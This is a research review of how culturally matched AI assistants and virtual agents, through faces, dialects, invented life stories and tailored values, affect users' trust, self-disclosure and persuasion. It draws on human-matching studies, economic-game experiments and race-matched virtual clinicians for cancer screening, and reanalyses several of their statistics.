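# Culturally Matched AI Assistants: Effects on Trust, Self-Disclosure and Persuasion

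## What cultural matching is and why it could affect trust

Cultural matching means giving an AI assistant cues that mark it as a member of the user's cultural, ethnic, linguistic or national group. The cue can be a face, an accent, a name, a dialect, an invented biography or a set of values. Some developers hope that people will trust such an assistant more. But people may also trust it more than it deserves, tell it things they would otherwise keep to themselves, or let it change their minds for poor reasons.

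Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, built a chatbot that matches its user by life story. Someone worried about work first answers questions from a program that runs on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. After every two turns, the software checks whether it has enough information. Once it does, it generates five fictional characters who share the user's worry but differ in details such as age or profession. A computer science student anxious about finding a job might see a 26-year-old graduate who struggled to break into AI research. The user picks one, and the chatbot then talks as that character, describing invented memories of feeling overwhelmed at work and what helped.

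Of the 170 people in the final analysis, those who talked to the invented peer reported more rapport than those who talked to a plain chatbot or to one that made only generic remarks about its feelings. The clearest gains were in how relevant the conversation felt and in the sense of a bond. Oh and colleagues point out that only the users with a persona got to choose whom they talked to, which may explain some of the difference. The study matched the peer to users by their problem, not by ethnicity or nationality, but a developer could add either to the profile without changing the method.

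### The cues, from surface to depth

A developer can give an on-screen figure a certain skin tone, give the assistant's voice an accent, or call it Aisha instead of Alice without changing the words it says to the user. Matching the user's sociolect, a way of speaking associated with a social group, goes slightly deeper because it changes the wording, though the meaning stays roughly the same. African American English is the sociolect that researchers have studied most in this context. A claimed life story adds content, since the assistant now asserts things about where it grew up and what it went through. Norms and values shape the advice itself, for example on how bluntly to correct an older person or how much a family's wishes should count in a career decision. Matching opinions is the deepest form, in which the assistant takes the side of the user's group on a disputed question.

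In an experiment, researchers can change an assistant's face or name while keeping every sentence the same, so that only the apparent speaker differs. This is source matching. Changing the assistant's values or opinions also changes the message. Fitting the content to the user's group, values or situation is message tailoring, whoever delivers it. Dialect doesn't fit neatly into either category. If a tailored assistant is more convincing, the effect may come entirely from the better-fitting argument rather than from shared identity.

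### How a model acquires them

The easiest method is a written persona. Before the conversation starts, a developer gives the model a paragraph of instructions describing who the assistant is and how it talks. Oh and colleagues did all their matching this way, without retraining anything. A user profile or memory feature works more slowly, storing details such as the user's home town, religion or mother tongue as they come up and using them in later answers. A model can also infer a good deal from the user's own writing. Someone who types in Swiss German is probably from Switzerland, and the model may reply in Swiss German without anyone having decided that it should.

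Training changes a model more than any of these methods does. Developers can train it on text from a region, or on answers that people there prefer, and then no instruction needs to mention the region.

National assistants combine several of these methods. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a pilot of a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI counts both local accents and "cultural norms and values" as part of local relevance. Through a programme for governments, it also offers a customized ChatGPT for a country's citizens, "localized in their language and for their culture". In the products OpenAI provides directly to consumers, localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented" under the company's rules. Where the law forces an omission,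 the user is supposed to learn of it in the answer itself.

On the day OpenAI published that limit, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working with G42, an Emirati technology firm, on a version for the United Arab Emirates that would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, the method was post-training, or further training of an existing model, and the result would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect. One person involved said a key goal was a chatbot whose political line would be consistent with the monarchy's. The two announcements may not formally conflict, because the Emirati version was for the government's use and OpenAI's rule about facts covers what it offers to consumers. But the same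 project covered both dialect and political opinions, and a user who hears a familiar dialect cannot easily tell whether the chatbot's opinions have been matched too.

### Trust, reliance, self-disclosure and persuasion

A matched assistant could change how people feel about it and leave what they do untouched, so it pays to keep four outcomes apart.

Trust is a user's stated willingness to depend on the assistant. Researchers nearly always measure it by questionnaire, which is easy to administer but also easy to inflate, since agreeing with a friendly statement takes no effort. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the assistant's answer or advice when the user could refuse it. In a typical experiment, participants answer questions, see the assistant's answers, and can then change their own, and researchers count how often they switch. More reliance is good only when the assistant is right,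 because users who accept a matched assistant's errors end up worse off.

Self-disclosure means that a user reveals personal information to the assistant. Researchers measure it by counting words or personal facts, or by having people or software rate how intimate each message is. Oh and colleagues used a language model to score messages from 0 to 3. Users made a deep disclosure 62% of the time after the invented peer had confided something deep, and 25% of the time after its other turns. The plain chatbot never confided enough to allow the same comparison, but its users made deep disclosures after 38% of its ordinary turns. The persona therefore affected when people opened up. These percentages alone don't show whether people opened up more over the whole conversation, because that also depends on how often the peer confided.

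Persuasion is a change in attitude, intention or behaviour caused by a message or conversation. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate a claim before and after, then comparing the change with that in a group that had a different conversation or none. For example, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they believed a set of statements and how confident they were, had them discuss one statement with a chatbot, and measured how much their belief changed.

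Nothing is wrong with persuasion as such. A good doctor persuades. Smith and colleagues separate it from manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments and often works covertly, whereas persuasion can proceed through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate. In the case of AI they add a condition, that the system's objective is hidden from the user. The broader sense is the more useful one for matching: manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, in contrast to giving reasons. (Legal definitions add conditions of their own.)

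On this definition, an assistant that explains fractions in an Estonian accent is not manipulating anyone. The graduate who never existed is a harder case. When a person says "I went through this too", that is a good reason to listen, because people usually know something about what they have been through. A chatbot that says the same thing has had no such experience, so a user who gives the claim weight is making a sensible inference from a false premise.

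### Why matching might work

The oldest relevant idea is similarity-attraction, which the psychologist Donn Byrne developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It holds that people like those who resemble them. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, pooled 460 results from 313 laboratory and field studies. Attraction correlated at .47 with actual similarity and .39 with perceived similarity, both large correlations for social psychology. Actual similarity was most strongly linked to attraction when two people had not interacted, less strongly once they had, and not detectably in existing relationships. Perceived similarity predicted attraction in all three situations.

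An AI system has no ethnicity or home town, so giving it a face or a biography can create only perceived similarity. If the pattern seen between people carries over to AI, the effect should depend on whether users feel that the assistant is like them, and cues they don't notice or believe should make little difference. Attraction here also means liking, and people can like someone without taking their advice on important decisions.

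According to social identity theory, people draw part of their sense of who they are from the groups they belong to, and they favour those groups even when membership means almost nothing. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the classic demonstration, the minimal group experiment. In 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues asked boys aged 14 and 15 to guess the number of dots on a screen or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers then told the boys they were being grouped by their answers, but assigned them at random. Nobody knew who else was in which group. Each boy divided money between anonymous others, and the boys consistently favoured their own group, sometimes accepting less money for it if the other group got even less.

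If a shared taste for Klee is enough to produce favoritism, a shared language or nationality should be too. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also describe a 20-country study from 2025 that found in-group favoritism in every country, though its strength varied, and a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) on what makes it stronger. The most consistent factor was how salient the group was to people, for instance when they believed they had chosen it. This is relevant to the invented peers of Oh and colleagues, whose users did choose. However, these experiments measure how people share out money between group members, which doesn't show whether they would believe what a group member says about prostate cancer.

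Both theories are about people, but they could apply to machines if people treat computers as social actors, as Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s. In their view, people apply social habits such as politeness and reciprocity to machines even though they know they are dealing with machines. Experiments with virtual agents and robots have since tested whether people also show group loyalty to machines.

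The remaining theory concerns when these effects should lead to persuasion. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished a central route, on which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, on which they go by cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise, attractiveness or group. A matched face is almost by definition a peripheral cue, so it should sway people most when they are tired, distracted or not very interested. It should have less effect on people with a strong need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. But people may listen more carefully to someone from their own group, in which case a matched assistant with weak arguments would persuade them less than an unmatched one with the same arguments.

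### Why it might do nothing, or backfire

People do not necessarily think well of their own dialect. Listeners in many countries associate the standard language with intelligence and status, and rate other varieties lower on both. Native speakers of regional or minority varieties are often rated well on warmth, while speakers with foreign accents tend to be rated lower on warmth too. A dialect-speaking assistant might therefore seem friendlier but less intelligent. Sharing the user's dialect may not help. *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants*, a Freie Universität Berlin summary of research by Niklas Schulte and colleagues, reports that job candidates who spoke a non-standard variety were rated less hireable than otherwise identical speakers of the standard language. In what is close to a direct test of matching by speech, the disadvantage was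 no smaller when the interviewer also spoke a non-standard variety.

People's judgements of nationalities show the same split between warmth and competence. *Macro-Economic Inequality and National Stereotypes in 45 Non-Western Countries* (Gligorić, Jost and colleagues, 2025) asked 12,339 people to rate a typical member of their own nation, a typical Western European and a typical Western African. On average, they rated the Western European as more competent and assertive than their compatriot, but less warm. Respondents rated the Western European significantly more competent in 26 of the 45 countries, and their compatriot significantly more competent in 6. In 35 countries, they rated their compatriot warmer. Respondents in poorer countries favoured the Western European more strongly on competence and their compatriot more strongly on warmth.

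If a developer gave a medical assistant a local face in one of those 26 countries, users might find it kinder but doubt its medical advice. That could be a good trade-off for a companion app but a bad one for a diagnostic tool. Such stereotypes may also affect how people rate others without affecting the decisions they make about them. Gligorić and colleagues also had respondents read a news story about a worker who was unjustly arrested and hurt, and respondents awarded him about the same compensation whatever his nationality.

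Matching may also seem inauthentic. Tajfel's boys believed that they really shared a group with the others, whereas a user of a matched assistant usually knows that it has no upbringing and belongs to no community. The user may well wonder why someone chose its accent, and a dialect that is slightly off could come across as mimicry. Oh and colleagues warn that overly human behaviour can raise expectations that the system cannot meet, which can cause confusion or reduce trust. Theories about people barely cover this kind of inauthenticity, because most human speakers do not choose their ethnicity to suit the listener.

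### What matching does between people

Human studies give a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. The best controlled is a randomized trial by Loeb, Ravenell and colleagues (2023), *The Effect of Racial Concordance on Patient Trust in Online Videos*. They showed each of 2,904 Black and White American adults, all aged 40 or over, one of eight short videos about either prostate cancer screening or clinical trials. For each topic, a Black physician, a White physician, a Black patient and a White patient, all men, delivered the same script. Viewers then rated how far they trusted the information on a four-point scale, and the researchers counted "completely" or "most of it" as high trust.

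| Share of viewers with high trust | Black viewers (1,703) | White viewers (1,201) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black vs White presenter | 72.7% vs 64.3% | 76.8% vs 73.7% |
| Physician vs patient | 72.5% vs 64.6% | 78.6% vs 72.0% |
| Screening vs clinical trials | 70.7% vs 66.3% | 79.1% vs 71.4% |

A Black presenter gained about eight percentage points among Black viewers, but the presenter's race made no significant difference to White viewers. Loeb and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that Black Americans have more reason to mistrust the medical system. A medical qualification mattered about as much to Black viewers as a shared race, and they trusted a Black patient less than a Black physician.

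The result is weaker evidence for *matching* than it first appears. White viewers also leaned towards the Black presenters, by three points, although matching predicts that they would favour White presenters. Adjusted for the other features of the video, the odds of high trust were 1.48 times as high with a Black presenter among Black viewers (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.82) and 1.18 times as high among White viewers (0.91 to 1.54). The intervals overlap considerably, and a rough test of the difference between the two ratios gives a p-value of about .18, well above the usual threshold of .05. The two Black men may simply have been more convincing on camera to everyone. Similarly, *The Influence of Therapist Race on Preferences in Racial/Ethnic Matching* (Shuler, 2023) found that both Black and White college-age participants rated Black therapists more positively, although on some measures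 the preference was stronger among the Black participants.

The White viewers' result also does not prove that the presenter's race is irrelevant to them. The difference may have been non-significant only because the sample was too small. To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they set a margin in advance and check whether the effect falls inside it.

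An earlier experiment found no overall advantage for a shared race. In *African American women perceptions of physician trustworthiness* (Wiltshire, Allison and colleagues, 2018), 313 African American women aged 45 and over read descriptions of a clinic visit, some routine and some about a breast lump, each with a photograph of an imaginary doctor. The doctors varied in race, gender and age, but their scores on an index of five trust questions did not differ significantly. On single questions, the older Black woman, the closest match to many participants, was rated lowest. Her competence was rated 3.95 out of 5, against 4.23 for the older White man and 4.20 for the older Black man. Because the older Black man also scored higher than she did, race alone does not explain the gap, and a stereotype about who looks like a doctor probably explains more. Wiltshire and colleagues also cite a 2008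 study by Richard Street and colleagues, in which patients' trust was not associated with a sense of sharing a race or community with their physician, but was associated with a sense of sharing beliefs, values and ways of communicating. If that holds for assistants, shared values and ways of communicating matter more than a matching face.

All of these studies measure only ratings, but psychotherapy research also measures whether clients get better. *Racial/Ethnic Matching of Clients and Therapists in Mental Health Services* (Cabral and Smith, 2011) pooled several decades of that research and reported the average differences between groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d). In 52 studies of preferences, people had a fairly strong preference for a therapist of their own race or ethnicity (d = 0.63). In 81 studies where people rated actual or hypothetical therapists, they rated matched therapists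 higher, but the difference was half as large (d = 0.32). In 53 studies of treatment outcomes, clients with matched therapists did almost no better than other clients (d = 0.09).

The three averages come from different sets of studies, so they don't track whether the same clients came to care less about their therapist's ethnicity. Still, the decline fits what Montoya and colleagues found for similarity in general, where actual similarity mattered most before two people had interacted. After ten sessions, a client can judge a therapist from experience, which is better evidence than a surname. The effects also varied widely around these averages and were largest in studies of African Americans, for outcomes as well as preferences.

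## Virtual agents given an ethnicity: the laboratory experiments

Researchers tested cultural matching long before chatbots could hold an open conversation. They used virtual agents, which are animated characters that follow a script as they talk or play a game with the user.

Clifford Nass, Katherine Isbister and Eun-Ju Lee published an early result in 2000. According to Appiah and Elias in *Race-Specific Advertising on Commercial Websites*, people found agents of their own ethnicity more trustworthy and socially attractive than agents of another ethnicity, and conformed to them more. The conformity is the worrying finding because it concerns behaviour. Later experiments support the effect on ratings fairly well, but the effect on behaviour much less consistently.

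### A prisoner's dilemma with Japanese and American faces

In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo, Terada and Santos (2019) measured behaviour with money at stake. They had 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate.

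The researchers presented it as an investment game. In each round, both players pick a green or a blue project. If both pick green, each earns 5 points, and if both pick blue, each earns 4. If the choices differ, the player who picked blue earns 7 and the other earns 2. Green is the cooperative choice. Picking blue earns a player 2 points more in that round whatever the other player does, but if both pick it, each earns 1 point less than if both had picked green. Each point counted as one ticket in a lottery for about $30.

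The researchers told each participant that the other player was either another participant or an autonomous machine, but everyone played against the same script, which picked blue in the first round and then copied the participant's previous choice. Picking green, the cooperative choice, loses 2 points immediately but gains 3 in the next round, so someone who always picked green would finish with 97 points, and someone who always picked blue with 80. A participant who worked this out would cooperate more without feeling any warmer towards the other player. Cooperation in this game is therefore a rough measure of goodwill, and it doesn't quite measure reliance either, because nobody gives advice.

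The other player appeared on screen as a face typical of Japan or of the United States, and the face reacted to each round. In the cooperative version, it showed joy when both players had cooperated by picking green and regret after it had exploited the participant. In the competitive version, it showed joy after exploiting the participant and regret after mutual cooperation. A third version stayed neutral. The "American" face matched the American participants only loosely, because it was White and about 23% of them were not. They also recognized it as American less easily than the Japanese participants did.

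When the face came from the other country, participants cooperated in 41.15% of rounds with a supposed human and in 34.45% with a supposed machine, a significant difference (p = .042). There was no significant difference when the face came from their own country (p = .972). De Melo and colleagues concluded that people treat machines as an out-group by default, and that a simple cue of shared culture can reduce this bias.

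### How much of the gap the matched face closed

The two results don't establish that conclusion. De Melo and colleagues split the data into matched and unmatched pairs and analysed each half separately. As with the Black and White viewers of the health videos, a significant gap in one half and a non-significant gap in the other don't show that the two gaps differ. A rough direct comparison of the gaps, based on the standard errors in the article, gives a p-value of about .14.

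The natural explanation for the closed gap, that people cooperated more with the machine once its face matched their ethnicity, can be checked against the published averages. In the matched half, cooperation averaged 45.55% with cooperative emotions, 37.42% with neutral ones and 28.99% with competitive ones, or 37.3% overall. Supposed humans and machines differed there by only a fraction of a point, so cooperation with each must have been close to 37.3%.

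| Other player described as | Face from the other country | Face from own country | Change, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 41.2% | about 37.3% | −3.8 |
| Machine | 34.5% | about 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Average of the two | 37.8% | 37.3% | −0.5 |

More than half of the narrowing of the gap between humans and machines came from people cooperating less with humans who looked like compatriots. Average cooperation fell slightly. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that when no emotion was shown, participants tended to cooperate more with humans of the other culture than with humans of their own. They suggest that people may have been overcompensating to avoid seeming racist. That could be right, but the equal treatment of matched humans and machines depends heavily on this oddity in how people treated the humans.

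For assistant designers, the relevant comparison is between the matched and unmatched machines. Cooperation was 2.9 points higher with the matched machine, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −3 to +9. The article's statement that participants cooperated more with machines of their own culture is true of the averages, but a difference of that size could easily be chance, though it could also be real. Individual cooperation rates varied so much that an experiment would need about 2,000 people in each group to detect a three-point effect reliably, and this one had about 240.

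The emotions had a far larger effect. With a face from the other country, the cooperation rate was 45.42% when the face showed cooperative emotions and 29.34% when it showed competitive ones. The difference was about the same with a face from the participant's own country. (The article gives an F statistic of 558.71 for the own-country difference, which must be a misprint, since the averages and standard errors imply something near 9.) This 16-point difference is more than five times the apparent benefit of matching a machine's face, but it compares cooperative emotions with competitive ones. Compared with a neutral face, cooperative emotions raised cooperation by only 7 or 8 points, and that increase was not statistically significant.

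All three versions of the face were paired with the same script, so a smile did not indicate what the other player would do next, but people still responded to it. *Embodiment and interaction guidelines for designing credible, trustworthy embodied conversational agents* reported a similar pattern in users' ratings in 2003. Users preferred a youthful character of their own ethnicity, but found a character more credible when its body language was trustworthy. A developer who wants cooperation probably has more to gain from an agent's reactions than from its apparent origin.

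### Other games, other answers

An earlier experiment gives matching much stronger support. It used the dictator game, in which one player receives 20 lottery tickets and decides how many to give to another, who has no say. Researchers treat the game as a measure of altruism. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, first had 47 people play it with supposed humans and with computers. Participants gave the supposed humans 33% of their tickets and the computers 15%, even though nobody would get the prize if a computer won the lottery.

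The researchers then gave the recipients faces and repeated the game with 184 people at a business school in California, most of them Asian or White. Recipients with a face of the participant's own ethnicity got 23.26% of the tickets and the others got 12.80%, or about 4.7 tickets against 2.6. The effect was highly significant and about the same for human and computer recipients, and this time the researchers tested the interaction directly (p = .556). A matched face therefore increased giving to both humans and computers but didn't close the gap between them. In the later prisoner's dilemma, it supposedly closed that gap without changing total cooperation.

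The results may differ partly because participants had different information in the two games. In the dictator game, they could judge the recipient only by who the recipient seemed to be, whereas over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's choices soon provided better information. Actual similarity between people also matters most before they have interacted. If this explains the difference, a matched face on an assistant should have its largest effect at the start of the first conversation. But neither experiment tested this, and being generous to a stranger is very different from accepting a stranger's advice.

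The bias against machines that matching is supposed to correct may also vary by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play a single round of either the prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In the trust game, the first player can either take a safe 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first gets nothing. The Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt similarly about exploiting either. If Japanese users already treat machines as they treat people, there is no bias for a Japanese face to correct. De Melo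 and colleagues found no such difference between the two countries in 2019, perhaps because their participants played repeatedly and saw an expressive face, or because of the samples.

Dulam and Dancy (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, varied what they told people about an AI's training, which is closer to how a company might describe a national assistant. They recruited 1,008 people in the United States and analysed results from 935. In their game, the participant and an AI each steer a piece around a small grid. Trapping a pig between them earns 25 points, but the participant can instead leave through an exit for 5. Each move loses a point. Some participants read that the AI had learned by observing Black people, others that it had learned from White people, and a control group read nothing about race. Many also saw a photograph of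 a Black or White person. The AI in fact always used the same path-finding algorithm and had not learned from anyone.

The supposed training had no significant overall effect on scores (p = .12), but its effect varied with the participant's own race (p < .01). The details of this interaction don't support matching, although matching also predicts that the best label will depend on the user. Black participants scored lower in two of the three versions in which the AI had supposedly learned from Black people. A group of Asian, mixed-race and other participants, who matched neither label, favoured the AI that had supposedly learned from White people. In their written comments, all three groups were most positive about that AI. Dulam and Dancy link this to the long habit of portraying AI as White. If they are right, some users may see an AI associated with their own group as less like a proper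 AI.

The score depends on how few moves a player needs as well as on cooperation. In every treatment group, participants caught the pig in 60–70% of rounds and took the exit in 9–12%. The label may have changed how people played and what they thought of their partner, but it had little effect on whether they chose to cooperate.

### An exercise counsellor in two versions

None of these games involves persuasion. *The Impact of Linguistic and Cultural Congruity on Persuasion by Conversational Agents* (Yin, Bickmore and Cortés, 2010) tested persuasion with an on-screen counsellor who tried to change people's attitudes to exercise. The counsellor was either Katherine, who was Anglo-American, or Catalina, who was Latina, and each could speak English or Spanish through a synthetic voice.

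The two agents, Katherine and Catalina, differed in much more than their faces. Katherine appeared in an Anglo-American-looking home and talked about being born in New Hampshire and switching majors at university. Catalina appeared in a Latino-looking home and talked about her parents, her sister and a recent visit to her mother. The camera showed Catalina in close-up more often because the researchers had read that Latinos stand closer together when talking to family and friends. Each agent entered to a clip of music from her culture.

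The counsellors also differed in their arguments, with Katherine's generally about the user's own well-being and Catalina's about the people around the user. Both told a user with a busy schedule that half an hour of exercise a day is enough. Katherine then suggested getting off the bus a stop early, while Catalina suggested exercising with family or friends to spend time with them too.

Yin and colleagues recruited 43 people who were fluent in both languages. About 28 were Latinos born in Latin America, and the other 15 or so were Anglo-Americans who had spent at least two months there. Before and after the conversation, each participant ranked ten statements about exercise by importance, with 10 points for the most important and 1 for the least. The counsellor argued that some statements, such as one about stress relief, were important and that others, such as one about the time exercise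 takes, were not. To measure persuasion, the researchers added up the points for the statements she argued were important, subtracted the points for those she argued were not, and calculated how much the result changed after the conversation. For example, if stress relief rose from 6 points to 9 and lack of time fell from 9 to 6, the persuasion score would be 6.

This is a sensible way to measure an attitude. The results are harder to inflate than if people were asked whether the counsellor convinced them, because moving one statement up means moving another down. But they don't show whether anyone exercised more, and 65% of participants had already been exercising regularly for over six months.

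Yin and colleagues report no overall advantage for the matched counsellor, but the effect of matching depended on participants' need for cognition. Those who scored below the median changed their rankings more after talking to a counsellor of their own culture, and those above it changed theirs more after talking to one from the other culture (p = .024 for the interaction). Ratings of the counsellor's trustworthiness followed the same pattern (p = .039). Whether she spoke the participant's first or second language had no effect on persuasion.

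The theory of central and peripheral routes predicts the first half of this pattern more easily than the second. It implies that matching wouldn't help persuade people who enjoy weighing arguments, but wouldn't hurt either. Yin and colleagues, citing research by Dolinski and colleagues, suggest that feeling close to the speaker can weaken persuasion on topics that call for careful thought. Alternatively, the more reflective participants may have noticed the family talk and the music and found them contrived. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

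The reversal also may not be real. The design has two levels each of culture, language and need for cognition, so the 43 participants were spread over eight cells, with five or six people in each. Even ignoring language, the reversal depends on comparing four groups of about eleven, and one or two unusual people could change the average of such a group considerably. Splitting need for cognition at the median also treats someone just above it the same as the person with the highest score. The researchers tested several other factors too, including gender and computer experience, which made a significant result more likely to occur by chance. Under these conditions, a p-value of .024 justifies repeating the experiment with a few hundred people.

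Even a larger sample would not show what worked, because Catalina combined source matching with message tailoring. If a Latino participant found her convincing, the reason may have been her face, her stories about her mother, or simply that exercising with relatives was a better suggestion for that person. If Catalina was more persuasive to everyone, that advantage should partly cancel out, because she was the matched counsellor for Latinos and the unmatched one for Anglo-Americans. It would not cancel out completely, because there were nearly twice as many Latinos as Anglo-Americans.

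There is one hint against the better-argument explanation. People high in need for cognition should respond most to a better argument, yet they responded less well to the matched counsellor. But an argument tailored to the designers' idea of "Latino culture" may not have been better for the Latinos in the study. One participant identified with a narrower group than the designers had in mind, saying that Catalina seemed very Caribbean or South American and that "we are a little more reserved".

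All the participants rated themselves at least 5 out of 7 in both languages, so the result for language may not apply to people who struggle in their second language, for whom an assistant that speaks their first may be the only usable one. Participants saw the counsellor as more American when she spoke English and more Latina when she spoke Spanish, and in interviews many mentioned language as a reason for their judgement. One Latino participant said that the English-speaking Catalina seemed Americanized but "could be like me", since the participant was Hispanic and spoke English too. A cue can thus mark the agent's group without making the agent more persuasive, although with a sample of 43, an effect on persuasion would have had to be large to show up.

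The same researchers had earlier tested a Latino-tailored exercise counsellor over three months, and its users became more active than people who had no counsellor. This is evidence for exercise counselling, but the study had no unmatched counsellor, so the effect of the matching is unknown.

### Skin tone, teaching agents and advice

The effect of a face is easier to isolate when only its colour changes. In *Virtual Humans Elicit Skin-Tone Bias Consistent with Real-World Skin-Tone Biases* (Rossen, Johnsen and colleagues, 2008), White medical and physician-assistant students interviewed Edna, a life-size virtual patient with a lump in her breast. Edna had either light or dark skin, but always the same recorded voice, that of an older White woman. Four minutes into the interview she asked, "Could this be cancer?" Raters who did not know which Edna a student had seen then rated the empathy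 of the student's reply from 1 to 7.

Replies to the light-skinned Edna averaged 4.05 and replies to the dark-skinned one 2.98. Among the students who met the dark-skinned Edna, those with a stronger preference for White people on a test of unconscious bias also showed her less empathy (r = .79). These are large effects for a change of skin colour alone, but only 21 students took part, 12 with one Edna and 9 with the other. A simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about .14, though the researchers' combined analysis of the ratings was significant. The researchers left the few non-White students out of the analysis, so the experiment also can't separate a preference for one's own group from a bias against dark skin that other groups might share. Either would lead White users to favour a light-skinned agent, but a preference for their own group would lead Black users to favour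 a dark-skinned one.

Appiah and Elias did include Black users, in a study of agents on shopping websites. Black participants had more positive attitudes to a Black agent than to a White one, liked the website more and remembered more about the product. White participants showed no significant difference. This resembles the result for Black and White presenters in health videos, and the better recall suggests that a matched agent may also hold people's attention. But the study also tested an agent of ambiguous ethnicity, and overall it persuaded both groups as well as an agent of their own race did. If that holds generally, a developer could get most of the benefit without building a separate character for each group, as long as users don't see the agent as belonging to a different group from their own.

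Studies of teaching agents, which guide students through a lesson, also show clearer effects of matching on liking than on results. Baylor and Kim (2003), in *The Role of Gender and Ethnicity in Pedagogical Agent Perception*, randomly assigned 139 students a Black or White, male or female agent. Students found an agent of their own ethnicity significantly more engaging and affable. But the effects reported on students' satisfaction with their own performance, and on how well the agent helped them regulate their learning, came from the agent's gender, with male agents doing better on both. Appiah and Elias describe another 2003 study, by Baylor, Shen and Huang, in which students who could choose an agent preferred one of their own race. There is less evidence that students learn more from matched agents. Rossen and colleagues cite later work by Baylor and Kim as showing that an agent's race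 affects learning, but that effect may not come from matching the agent's race to the student's.

Ratings and behaviour diverged most sharply in an experiment on personal resemblance, an even closer match than ethnicity. *My agent as myself or another* (Li, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2007) compared agents that resembled the user with agents that did not. Users rated the agents that resembled them as more persuasive, but when they had created the agents themselves, they changed their choices less after hearing advice from the ones that resembled them.

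One possible reason is that people don't see advice from a copy of themselves as a second opinion. Another is that building the agent made them more attached to their own views. A follow-up study by Li and colleagues found that self-esteem also affected how people responded to an agent that looked like them, so the effect may differ between users. An agent that shares only the user's ethnicity might not meet the same resistance, because it still represents someone else. Even so, a developer relying only on these users' ratings would have chosen the less persuasive agent.

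## Race-matched virtual clinicians and cancer screening

Health assistants resemble today's AI assistants more closely than characters in investment games do, because they give advice that people can follow or ignore. One example is ALEX (Agent Leveraging Empathy for eXams), an animated clinician that urges people overdue for colorectal cancer screening to ask for a home stool test. ALEX can appear as a Black or White man or woman. The University of Florida's *Overview of Intervention* calls such figures "demographically matched virtual humans".

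ALEX sits in a digital exam room, asks multiple-choice questions and adapts its messages to the answers. It covers colonoscopy and several stool tests but mainly promotes the fecal immunochemical test (FIT), which is cheap and needs no preparation. It also shows how to collect a sample at home. Actors recorded the script in advance, so ALEX cannot answer a question its developers did not expect.

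### How community members shaped ALEX

*Development of a Credible Virtual Clinician Promoting Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Wilson-Howard, Vilaro and colleagues, 2021) describes how 25 Black men aged 50 to 73 helped design the Black male version of a virtual clinician. The first animated figure wore casual clothes. One man said it looked like a mummy, and others wanted it to wear a white coat. The team spent nine months rebuilding it with motion capture, Black male voice actors, a lab coat and a stethoscope. The lips still did not match the words, and some men stopped watching and read the subtitles instead. The team improved the face again and added a video in which a real African American doctor explains what a virtual human is.

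The men talked about ALEX as one of their own only after these changes. They called the figure "brother-doctor", and one said he could talk to it better than to a live doctor. Until then, the bad animation had apparently hidden any effect of the shared race. But only one focus group, with seven Black men in it, saw the final version, so this is weak evidence that they liked ALEX because of the match itself.

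Vilaro, Wilson-Howard and colleagues (2021) used comments from 53 Black women to revise the female version, as described in *Key changes to improve social presence of a virtual health assistant*. The team gave the figure a white coat, removed its gray hair and furrowed brow, and stopped marking "no" answers in red because the color seemed judgmental. Several women liked that this Black clinician's message was for everybody and did not single them out by race. One said, "she didn't put no color in there".

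Some women who didn't usually trust doctors said they would trust ALEX, because they thought a computer had more information and could pass it on without bias. ALEX was playing a recorded script, so their trust was based on a mistake. The questionnaires also support the redesign less than the comments do. Ratings of how trustworthy the figure looked did not differ significantly across the three animated versions (p = .26), though only about 40 women answered.

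### A trial with 2,267 people

Cooks, Duke and colleagues (2022), in *Telehealth and racial disparities in colorectal cancer screening*, tested the finished ALEX virtual clinicians on 840 Black and 1,427 White Americans aged 50 to 73, all overdue for screening. They randomly assigned each person a clinician who was of the same or the other race, male or female, and interactive or static. The interactive version talked and moved, while the static one gave the same information as text with still photos. The researchers excluded 188 people who did not finish the questions and analyzed the other 2,079.

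Afterwards, participants rated the clinician's credibility on five scales, such as untrustworthy to trustworthy, and its attractiveness on one scale. They rated relevance by how strongly they agreed that the information "was customized to me". The main outcome was how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they would talk to their clinician about screening with FIT.

Matching raised credibility (b = 0.56, p = .01) and relevance (b = 0.47, p = .01) more for Black participants than for White participants. The coefficients are in log odds, so 0.56 means that matching multiplied the odds of a higher credibility rating by a factor about 1.75 times as large for Black participants as for White participants. The difference for screening intention was not significant (b = 0.29, p = .10).

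The 95% confidence interval printed for that last result, 0.05 to 0.64, can't be right. It excludes zero, which would require a p-value below .05, and the reported p-value isn't. The article almost certainly lost a minus sign. An interval from −0.05 to 0.64 fits the p-value and is centered at 0.29, as it should be.

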